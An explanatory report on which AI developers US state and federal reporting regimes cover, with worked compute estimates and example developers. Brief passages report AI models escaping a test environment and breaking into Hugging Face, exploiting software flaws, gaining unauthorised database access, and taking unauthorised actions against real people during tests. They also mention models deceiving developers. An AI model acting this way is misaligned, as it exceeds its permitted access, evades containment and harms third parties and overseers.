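# Blind spots in AI oversight that covers only established developers

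## How a reporting regime decides whom it sees

Governments that oversee advanced artificial intelligence (AI) learn much of what they know about it from the companies that build it. A reporting regime determines which developers must disclose information, what they must disclose, and who receives it. In the United States and the European Union, the heaviest duties fall on a small group of well-known laboratories, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Start-ups, foreign companies, universities and small firms also build AI models or adapt ones that others have released. A regulator may therefore know a good deal about the largest laboratories and very little about other developers. How much this matters depends on how much harm arises from those other developers, which is hard to find out because they report so little.

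### What regulators collect

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers most of the usual kinds of information. Its text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also summarise the results of their risk assessments when they release a model, and send a state office regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. Every developer within the law's scope must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. European law adds a form of registration by requiring developers to notify the European Commission of any model that meets the law's test for "systemic risk". Some governments go further and keep a registry, an official list on which developers must enter themselves, their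 models or their services.

Incident reports are the only item here that records harm after it has happened. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, lists what designers of a reporting system must decide, including which events count, what a report contains, who must report, who may report voluntarily, and who can read the reports. It favours compulsory reports from developers alongside voluntary ones from users. California lets members of the public report incidents, but its law defines a critical safety incident by reference to the most compute-intensive models, so harm from a small developer's model falls outside the definition, whoever reports it.

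### Why the rules start with large laboratories

One reason is that the leading developers are few and easy to name. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates the computing capacity of five of them at the end of 2025. The estimates range from the equivalent of about 0.6 million Nvidia H100 chips at SpaceXAI to about 1.7 million at OpenAI. OpenAI has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on computing in 2026. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, attributes the dominance of a few large companies to these high costs.

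Companies with large budgets can afford lawyers and safety staff. A safety framework takes roughly the same effort to write whether the developer employs twenty people or five thousand, so it takes up a far larger share of a small firm's staff time. Other fields also make allowances for small firms. Bommasani and colleagues cite US workplace-safety rules, which partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs. Regulators have limited staff too, and each additional developer gives them more documents to read.

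The reason most specific to AI is that new dangers are expected to appear first in the largest models. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a US law journal, points to abilities that seem to arrive suddenly as models grow. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, for instance, and larger versions did much better. Critics reply that the jump comes from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying improvement is gradual. The article answers that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones people care about, since a nearly correct sum is still wrong. If dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models, watching those models gives everyone else time to prepare defences before the abilities spread.

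That argument supports starting with the largest developers, but it gives much weaker support for covering only them, because their lead does not last. The same article cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling computing budgets about every nine months. At that rate, achieving the same result three years later would take about a sixteenth of the computation. California's legislators accept in the law's own findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

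### Measuring a model by its training compute

To single out large developers a law needs a threshold, a value of compute, revenue or spending above which a developer has duties. The most common measure is training compute: the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For language models a simple estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or fragments of words it processes. The factor of six has a plain origin. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the training program works out how to correct the error. The word "active" matters because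 some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and only that fraction adds to the count.

The European Commission (2025) works through an example in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models. A model with 3.8 billion parameters, all of them active, trains on 3.3 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is about 1,300 times higher. The Commission also accepts a hardware-based estimate, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so an outsider with access to the bills could check this estimate. Neither method is exact, and the Commission tolerates an error of 30%.

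Training compute is appealing partly because a developer can estimate it while still planning a model. Tests of dangerous abilities have to wait until the model exists, and nobody can count its users before release. But compute is only a proxy. It doesn't measure how widely people use a model, and models for images or biology need far less of it than language models do. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a compute threshold, if lawmakers use one at all, may work best as an easily applied first filter that picks out developers for a closer look. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong.

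### Capable models without a large training run

A compute threshold works well when each developer trains its own model from scratch, but many do not. They can instead start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (its weights) other people can download, run and modify. Once copies have spread, the original developer cannot withdraw them or see what others do with them.

The most common modification is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. The result is a derivative, a model made by modifying or combining existing ones. Fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the original compute, but it can improve a model substantially. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* puts the gains from fine-tuning and other improvements after the main training run at the equivalent of 5 to 30 times more training compute.

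In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which passes on part of the stronger model's ability without requiring access to its weights. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer need not count the compute used to train the stronger model. Two models of similar ability can therefore have very different official compute totals, because one gained much of its ability from compute that is counted in another developer's total or not counted at all.

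### Four ways to be missed

Coverage is the share of developers, models or harm that falls inside a reporting regime. A developer can drop out of a regulator's view in four ways, which need different remedies.

A reporting regime may miss a developer because it falls below a threshold. Risk rises gradually, so some developers just below the threshold will resemble those just above it. A poor choice of measure can do more damage than a poor choice of number. Bommasani and colleagues warn against general tests of company size such as headcount, which could leave out influential developers like the Chinese company DeepSeek and include huge firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

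A developer may also go unseen because its model falls outside the legal category, whatever the model's size. The EU's main rules for AI models apply to general-purpose ones. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a model that only transcribes speech or forecasts the weather stays outside these rules even if its training compute exceeds the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses as a marker. Such models could be covered only by changing the definition, since lowering the compute threshold would not bring them in.

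A government can also make demands only of companies that operate or sell in its jurisdiction, and a foreign developer can post a model's weights online without having an office or a customer in the country where people download them. Developers also have some choice over where their computing takes place, because they can rent computing power over the internet, so strict rules in one place may push data centres to another.

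Finally, a developer may fail to report despite a clear duty to do so. Survey statisticians distinguish this problem from the other three. Eckman and Kreuter's *The Undercoverage–Nonresponse Tradeoff* uses "coverage" to mean that a person has some chance of being selected for a survey, and "response" to mean that a selected person takes part. Low response is common even where the law requires an answer. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of poor compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. They also describe an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide whether it applied to them, and as a result many disclosed nothing. When a company discloses nothing under such a rule, a regulator cannot tell whether it had nothing to report or ignored the rule.

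### What the missing developers do to the picture

Statisticians have a formula for the error that arises when a count leaves people out. Ferreira and Goyeneche (2026), in *Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample*, apply it to Uruguay's 2023 census. In slightly different notation it reads

bias = (N_u / N) × (mean of covered − mean of uncovered)

Here N is the size of the whole population (no longer a number of parameters), and N_u is the number of members the count missed. The means are averages of the quantity being measured, such as income or, for AI developers, incidents per year. The bias is the average among covered members minus the true average. It depends on both how many members are missed and how different they are, so missing a few very different members can distort the average more than missing many similar ones. Uruguay's census missed about 10.3% of the population, including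 about 18% of people in Montevideo's poorest areas and 3% in its richest, so the raw results made the country look better off than it was.

Suppose that 10 large AI laboratories have 3 incidents each in a year, and that 5,000 small developers have one incident for every 50 developers. If only the large laboratories report, the regulator hears of 30 incidents, and another 100 go unrecorded.

The formula gives a bias of (5,000/5,010) × (3 − 0.02), or about 2.97 incidents per developer. In the reports, the average developer has 3 incidents a year, but the true figure is about 0.026. The reports make the typical developer look far more dangerous than it is, while leaving out 77% of all incidents. Regulators usually care more about the total, and a very large number of developers with a very low incident rate can have more incidents in total than a few developers with a high rate.

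Different assumptions can reverse the answer. If the small developers have 0.002 incidents each, they produce 10 in all, and the regulator hears of 30 out of 40. At 0.006 each, the two groups produce the same number. Severity matters as much as frequency. If the original 100 unseen incidents each do a hundredth of the damage of an incident at a large laboratory, the regulator learns of about 97% of the harm while hearing of fewer than a quarter of the incidents. This is the central numerical argument for watching mainly the largest developers. A single accident at a small developer could defeat it, though, if it were catastrophic as California's law defines the term, with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. Such an accident would outweigh a great many minor ones.

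A regulator cannot tell from large laboratories' reports alone which of these cases is closest to the truth, so it needs a second source. The US Census Bureau's *Coverage Rates Definitions* describes the standard check, which compares a survey's estimate of a population with an independent one. AI has only partial equivalents. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports at least 324 models that probably exceeded 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, only 156 of which met the standard for Epoch's list of notable models. It does not count fine-tuned versions separately, partly because they are hard to track. Even a careful outside count is therefore less complete for smaller models and derivatives, which official reporting also covers least.

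A complete list of developers would still leave much unknown. Uruguay's statistical office used administrative records to add some 350,000 missing people to its totals, but the records showed little about them beyond sex, age and rough location. The office also tried to fill in the households that enumerators could not contact, one part of the gap, with data copied from similar households that had answered. The results barely changed, because the copied data reproduced what the office already had. Estimating small developers' incidents from those of large laboratories would have the same problem.

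### Five example developers

The five invented developers below make the gaps easier to compare. Their figures are chosen so that rules based on compute, money, purpose or location sort the developers differently.

| Developer | Who it is | Model | Training compute | Finances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Established laboratory | Closed, general-purpose | 10^27 FLOP | $20 billion in yearly revenue |
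| B | Start-up | Closed, general-purpose | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $2 billion spent in three years, no revenue |
| C | Foreign entrant | Open-weight, general-purpose | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Not specified |
| D | Small firm | Fine-tuned copy of an open-weight model | 10^22 FLOP of its own, on a model trained with 2 × 10^26 | Not specified |
| E | University laboratory | Biological | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | Not specified |

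Developer A is the kind of company lawmakers usually have in mind. B has trained a model on a similar scale, but whether it counts as large depends on whether the test uses revenue or spending. C used about a thirtieth of the compute in California's threshold and is based in another country, but its model is available everywhere. D contributed one part in 20,000 of the compute behind its model, so whether a law covers D depends almost entirely on whether the original training run counts as D's. E used nearly as much compute as C, but its model would not count as general-purpose under many laws.

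## California's frontier AI law and its copies in New York and Illinois

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that use the same two tests to decide which developers have duties, so the three states mostly leave out the same developers.

### Two tests and two sets of duties

A company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 when it trains, or starts to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 FLOP. The law defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose outputs and can be adapted to many tasks. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory owned by a large retailer could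 count as large without having sold any AI. A start-up whose revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2026 becomes large in January 2027.

The statute, in the copy that AGORA holds, divides the main duties like this:

| Duty or penalty | Frontier developer below the revenue test | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
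| Make no materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Not retaliate against whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | No | Yes |
| Fines of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

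Some summaries, including the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, describe SB 53 as applying only to companies that meet both tests. That paper also carries over two provisions from earlier drafts, a maximum fine of $10 million and a power for the attorney general to redefine the law's scope. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) more accurately says that most of the duties apply only to companies that meet both tests. The remaining duties are all that California requires of a company like developer B.

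The basic report the law requires covers only the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The developer need not publish test results or the amount of compute it used. The section on fines covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that conceals an incident breaks the law but does not risk a fine under it. A smaller developer's safety staff can put some pressure on it, since they can sue if it punishes them for reporting a serious danger.

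SB 53 also leaves out smaller models from the companies it covers. If a large laboratory releases a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, it has no duty to publish a report on that model or to tell the state about an incident involving it. The law only encourages it to report such incidents. The whistleblower rules are broader and protect frontier developers' employees who raise concerns about any of their employer's foundation models.

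### Who counts as the developer of a modified model

The compute total for a model includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) or other material modification. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then spends another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model crosses the threshold after its main training run has finished. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that this could happen under New York's nearly identical definition.

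The answer is less clear when different companies do the original training and the fine-tuning. Suppose Developer D uses 10^22 FLOP to fine-tune a model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26. The total is 2.0001 × 10^26, so D's copy seems to be a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold, and D used only a ten-thousandth of that amount, so the most natural reading is that D has no duties. The September 2025 bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection fits this reading because it describes a frontier developer as someone with access to the required level of compute.

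A lawyer could still argue the opposite, because the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the part of the law that adds the original training run to the total. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether New York's law applies to them. The natural reading also has the odd consequence that nobody would have to publish anything about some models above the threshold. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^25, the finished model is above the threshold, but neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer.

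### The coverage that California gave up

An earlier bill, SB 1047, explicitly addressed modified models. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), it covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost above $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on a developer's duties.

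Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that the original developer stayed responsible for any smaller fine-tuned copy. Under that reading, a company that might never have heard of D would have been responsible for D's copy. But the clause on smaller fine-tuned copies mentions only those that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune, so read literally, it might not have covered a very cheap copy like D's.

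Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill ignored whether people would use a model in high-risk settings or with sensitive data.

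Taken at face value, that is an argument for covering more developers or choosing them by a different measure. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, did neither. It kept the 10^26 FLOP threshold and had no tier for fine-tuned models. Its duties are much lighter and mostly require disclosure, whereas SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

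After the veto, Newsom commissioned the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which considered much more than compute in its advice on which developers a law should cover. It compared possible thresholds by how early a developer can apply them, how easy they are to measure and whether outsiders can verify the result. It found no single measure adequate and recommended that lawmakers create ways to change both the measure and its cutoff.

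SB 53 was closer to this advice in July 2025 than when it passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from that month, describes a version with a compute test and no revenue test. From 2027, the attorney general could have redefined "large developer" by regulation. If the attorney general found that less well-resourced developers, or developers far behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general would have had to report promptly to the legislature and propose a way to manage that risk. Imposing duties on those developers would still have required a new law.

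The committee then proposed a revenue test of $100 million, a figure that the AI company Anthropic had recently used in its own proposal, to spare smaller start-ups. It presented the change as a response to the California Report's doubts about compute. That reasoning is weak. If compute is a poor guide to danger, some dangerous models will have low compute totals. Adding a revenue test to the compute test cannot bring those models in, because it can only exclude developers.

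By September the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. The committee's later analysis attributes this and other cuts to opponents' concerns. The bill also lost its yearly audits, which were to start in 2030, and the attorney general's power to adjust its scope. The final law has no clause on less well-resourced developers, only the finding about smaller companies described earlier. One September change widened coverage by giving basic duties to developers that do not meet the revenue threshold, which would have had no duties under the July amendments.

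### New York's short-lived rule on distillation

The New York State Senate's text of the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act treated a model as a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from another frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, however few operations that took. The bill passed a few months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had drawn attention to how much a newcomer could do with limited compute.

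The clause could cover a well-funded company that distilled one of its models, but not a low-budget imitator, because the law placed its main duties on "large developers". That term required more than $100 million of total compute spending as well as a frontier model costing over $5 million. A newcomer that spent $6 million on one distilled model, and little else, would have made a frontier model as the law defined it but would not have had those duties.

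Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments of March 2026 removed the distillation clause, the cost tests and a yearly audit, and adopted California's definitions almost word for word. The amendments take effect on 1 January 2027.

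Dropping the spending test matters at least as much as dropping the distillation clause, because AI start-ups can spend heavily for years before they sell anything. Developer B has spent $2 billion and has no revenue. It would have been a large developer under New York's original law if the compute for its model cost more than $100 million, but it is not one under the amended law.

The amended law does give New York some tools that California lacks. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, and Cooley notes that the office has broad power to make rules, including to consider further reporting requirements. From 2028, the office must also publish a yearly report with any changes it recommends to the law. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

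The office will also keep a small registry. Under the New York State Senate's text of the amended act, a large frontier developer must file a statement of its names, addresses, main owners and contacts before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The filing lasts for up to two years, and the office must publish a list of those who file. This may help officials find out who owns a company or whom to call in an emergency. It will not help them much to discover new developers. Only companies with frontier models and over $500 million in revenue have to file, so B would not appear on the list, and the companies that do are already the easiest to find.

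### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) reports the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. Cooley gives 1 January 2028 as the starting date for the act as a whole, while Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives 1 January 2027.

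The act's main addition is a yearly independent audit for large frontier developers. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that auditor and developer may have no financial interest in each other, and that the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report. The auditors check whether a company has followed its own safety framework, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

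Illinois's audit requirement fills a gap in California's law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 has no systematic check on compliance, which leaves the state to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. But audits give Illinois better information only about developers it already knows, because an auditor does not arrive until a company has accepted that it meets both tests for coverage.

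### How California could adjust the scope

The main route for correcting SB 53's scope is a yearly review by the California Department of Technology, with the first due by 1 January 2027. The department must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but only the legislature can act on its advice. The department must consider how early and easily a developer can tell that the law applies to it, and whether outsiders can check. It must also match any federal definition as far as the law's purposes allow.

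This review might not look below the frontier at all. Under the statute, the definitions should fit models "at the frontier" and developers that are "well-resourced". If the largest training runs reach 10^28 FLOP, the department could follow that instruction by raising the threshold, which would release some developers that the law now covers. The committee expected something different in its September analysis. It wrote that catastrophic harm may come to need less compute as training becomes more efficient, and that the department could instead recommend tests based on a model's abilities. The statute's wording allows either approach. The deleted July clause would have settled the matter by requiring an official to look at developers behind the frontier.

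Reports from the public are a weaker check. California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from frontier developers but may choose whether to review reports from anyone else. From 2027, it will produce a yearly anonymised summary of the reports it has reviewed. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require that death, injury or other harm has already happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

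This definition is narrow even for the largest laboratories. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, notes that AI models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Such an intrusion might not be reportable if it injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. The report says California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape the law's effect for years.

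### Counting the models above the line

Outside estimates in 2025 put few models above 10^26 FLOP. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace put the number at "only a few" that October, and the United States Studies Centre, which charts training compute using Epoch AI's data, put it at three. A model's training compute does not fall after release, so a correct count from 2025 is now a minimum. The largest training runs have also been growing quickly. The committee's September analysis cites a projection that some models would use about 100 times as much compute in 2026 as in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030.

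Nobody outside the companies can count these models exactly, because developers often keep the necessary figures private and SB 53 does not require them to publish a compute total. Under the formula from the previous section, training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Training it on 60 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above it. An outsider who knows the number of parameters but not the number of tokens therefore cannot tell whether the law applies, and the compute used in later rounds of reinforcement learning may be even harder to estimate. A developer near the threshold decides for itself whether it is covered, and outsiders would have little chance of proving it wrong.

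Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which supports the law, warns that its fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP will eventually include outdated models and miss equally powerful ones trained more efficiently. It gives a doubling time of 16 months for algorithmic efficiency, compared with nine months in the estimates cited earlier.

Developer C's 3 × 10^24 FLOP is about 33 times below the threshold, or roughly five doublings. If training efficiency doubles every nine months, it would take less than four years for a training run of C's size to match what 10^26 FLOP achieved at the start. If it doubles every 16 months, it would take almost seven years. The threshold goes out of date in both cases, but the slower pace leaves much more time to update it through yearly reviews.

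### The case for keeping the law narrow

California's legislators wanted to track the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies behind them, and a high threshold is a simple way to do this. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* presents the law as a first step that collects evidence through structured disclosure, so that later rules need not rely on guesswork. *Trust but Verify* similarly argues that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policies, while waiting may leave society exposed. Disclosure gives lawmakers information without committing them to much.

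There is also a political argument for narrow coverage, which is that a narrow law collects more information than a broad bill that never passes. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which had broader coverage and heavier duties than SB 53. New York's governor agreed to sign a broader bill only if the legislature narrowed it. Anthropic, one of the companies SB 53 regulates, supported the law, and it became a model for two more states.

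These are good reasons for the law's light duties and for starting with the largest laboratories. The argument from evidence is a weaker defence of the boundary itself. California will learn from SB 53 how large developers manage risk, and perhaps how often their models cause serious incidents. But the law will produce almost no evidence about developers below 10^26 FLOP, and those are the developers a future legislature would have to decide whether to include. The law's basic tier also suggests that a wider boundary need not be a heavy burden, because a developer can quickly compile the seven facts in the basic report. California could require that report at a lower threshold without requiring a safety framework from any additional developers.

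### The five developers under these laws

The current laws treat the five example developers alike in all three states, apart from some differences in deadlines, audits and exemptions. The two earlier designs would have treated B, and perhaps D, differently.

| Developer | SB 53 and its copies | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | RAISE Act before amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: established laboratory | All duties | All duties | All duties |
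| B: start-up without revenue | Basic duties | All duties, if its model's compute cost over $100 million | All duties, on the same condition |
| C: foreign open-weight entrant | None | None | None, unless it distilled its model and met the spending tests |
| D: small fine-tuner | Probably none | None of its own, though the original developer may have been responsible | None |
| E: university biology laboratory | None | None | None |

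A has all the duties, although California's largest fine for a single violation is 0.005% of A's yearly revenue. B trained a model with twice the threshold compute and may have abilities close to A's, yet it can release that model without telling anyone how B tested it. That changes in the January after B's revenue passes $500 million, or earlier if a company with that much revenue takes control of it.

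E falls outside these laws because its compute is about one-fiftieth of the threshold. Its specialised biological model probably also lacks the general purpose that the definition of a foundation model requires. If E were an accredited university in New York, that state's exemption for academic research would also apply. E's model is the clearest example of the smaller, specialised models that Newsom described in his veto message, but the law he later signed does not cover it.

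If somebody uses D's modified copy in an attack that kills more than 50 people, D probably has no duty to report it. The company that trained the original model is a frontier developer, and the state could argue that the attack concerns one of its frontier models. But the 15-day reporting period starts only when that company discovers the incident, and it may not know that D's copy exists.

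## US federal review of closed models and the competing bills in Congress

The federal government asked for this kind of information before any state did. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or planning to train, general-purpose models with more than 10^26 operations. The companies had to describe how they protected their models' weights and share the results of safety tests. A lower threshold applied to biological models. The order had no revenue or spending test, so developer B would have had to file the same reports as developer A. It also called for reports from anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster, which could help officials notice a developer that had not reported its training. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and no general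 federal rule replaced it for more than a year.

### A voluntary review with a classified benchmark

The current arrangement began with an executive order in June 2026. Developers may give the government a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before release, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The order provides for a classified benchmark of advanced hacking abilities to guide that decision.

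On 4 August, officials presented OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies with a framework for carrying out the order, and those present agreed to it. The White House does not plan to publish it. People briefed on the meetings told the news site Axios (*Scoop*) that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

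Those limits address a danger, because a model can do harm before its release. OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its most advanced models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, cites an analysis in which Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. But officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, so a company could use a model internally for months before the limits begin.

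The government also has separate testing agreements with five laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign, in August 2024. Like the framework, these agreements give officials a closer view of companies they already know.

Unlike a compute threshold, a test based on a model's abilities could cover a small developer that reached a dangerous level with little compute. That advantage is mostly theoretical in this framework, because officials can run their classified benchmark only on models they have, and a developer outside the meetings cannot run it to find out whether its own model would be covered.

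What counts as "state of the art" also changes over time. Suppose officials review the best models in June because they can break into well-defended networks. By December a start-up's model can do the same, but the leading models have improved, so the start-up's is not state of the art. Defenders have had six months to prepare, but a model with the capability that worried officials in June may fall outside the framework. Sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would probably be left out.

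### The exemption for open-weight models

The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defends this choice in *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026). A closed developer controls one definite model, its safeguards and its release date, so reviewers know what they are testing. After an open-weight release, other people fine-tune the model, compress it and connect it to tools. Oktenli argues that a federal test of the original could be obsolete within days while users still treated the model as officially approved.

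Oktenli also argues that a compulsory review would favour companies that can afford months of legal costs, and that China would gain if American open models became slower and more expensive to release. Open weights also have security benefits, because independent researchers can study the model and operators of critical infrastructure can run it without sending sensitive data to a supplier. Oktenli would rather test high-risk systems where people use them, with the tools and permissions the systems actually have.

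The point about later versions is a good reason not to treat a federal test as a safety certificate, but a weaker reason not to test at all. A test before release would show what the original model can do, which is a rough minimum for what someone could do with a modified copy. Testing before release also matters more for an open model, because its developer cannot withdraw it later.

Oktenli's strongest evidence is that the summer's known incidents involved closed models. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These cases support close attention to the largest laboratories. They are much weaker evidence about open models, because the public learned of them through a large company's disclosure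 and a government institute's tests of large companies' models. Few organisations can see what people do with modified open models.

Critics of the exemption mostly point to China. Nolan notes that the framework leaves out the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, suggests the framework could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy replies that a voluntary scheme was never the right way to deal with Chinese models, because their developers have little reason to seek the US government's favour. The administration has considered other measures, including trade restrictions and a rule that would make American companies liable for security breaches caused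 by Chinese models they host.

Hoefer is right that inviting Chinese laboratories would probably yield little information. Officials can also download an open-weight model and test it without permission, but only once it is available to everyone else. The exemption therefore mainly deprives officials of early knowledge about open models from American developers, who might well have cooperated.

That exemption may not last. According to Mitchell, officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration was still withholding details. Outsiders have no official text they can check to see whether the exemption remains.

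### Complaints from companies outside the room

Smaller and open-source laboratories told Nolan that customers may come to prefer closed models because they look "government-approved". Some companies that release open weights do not know whether they could submit a model, or what would happen if they did. Others see the exemption as an advantage, because a company trying to catch up with the leaders would face fewer obstacles. A developer outside the review avoids a delay of up to 30 days but misses contact with officials and whatever reassurance a review gives customers.

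The secrecy has drawn criticism from people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, argues that a rulebook known only to technology companies cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about overregulation, fears an arbitrary licensing system created in secret. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation has filed a freedom-of-information request for the document. The secrecy also limits which developers are covered, because a developer that does not know the criteria can hardly volunteer under them.

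### Three tiers in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives in July as H.R. 9925. It would replace voluntary review with legal duties under a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) traces the bill to a June discussion draft that also covered workforce development and AI literacy. The bill will lapse if it has not passed before a new Congress meets in January 2027.

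The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and those in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the tiers below. The financial tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates.

| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
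| Large frontier developer | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; report on risks from internal use; register |
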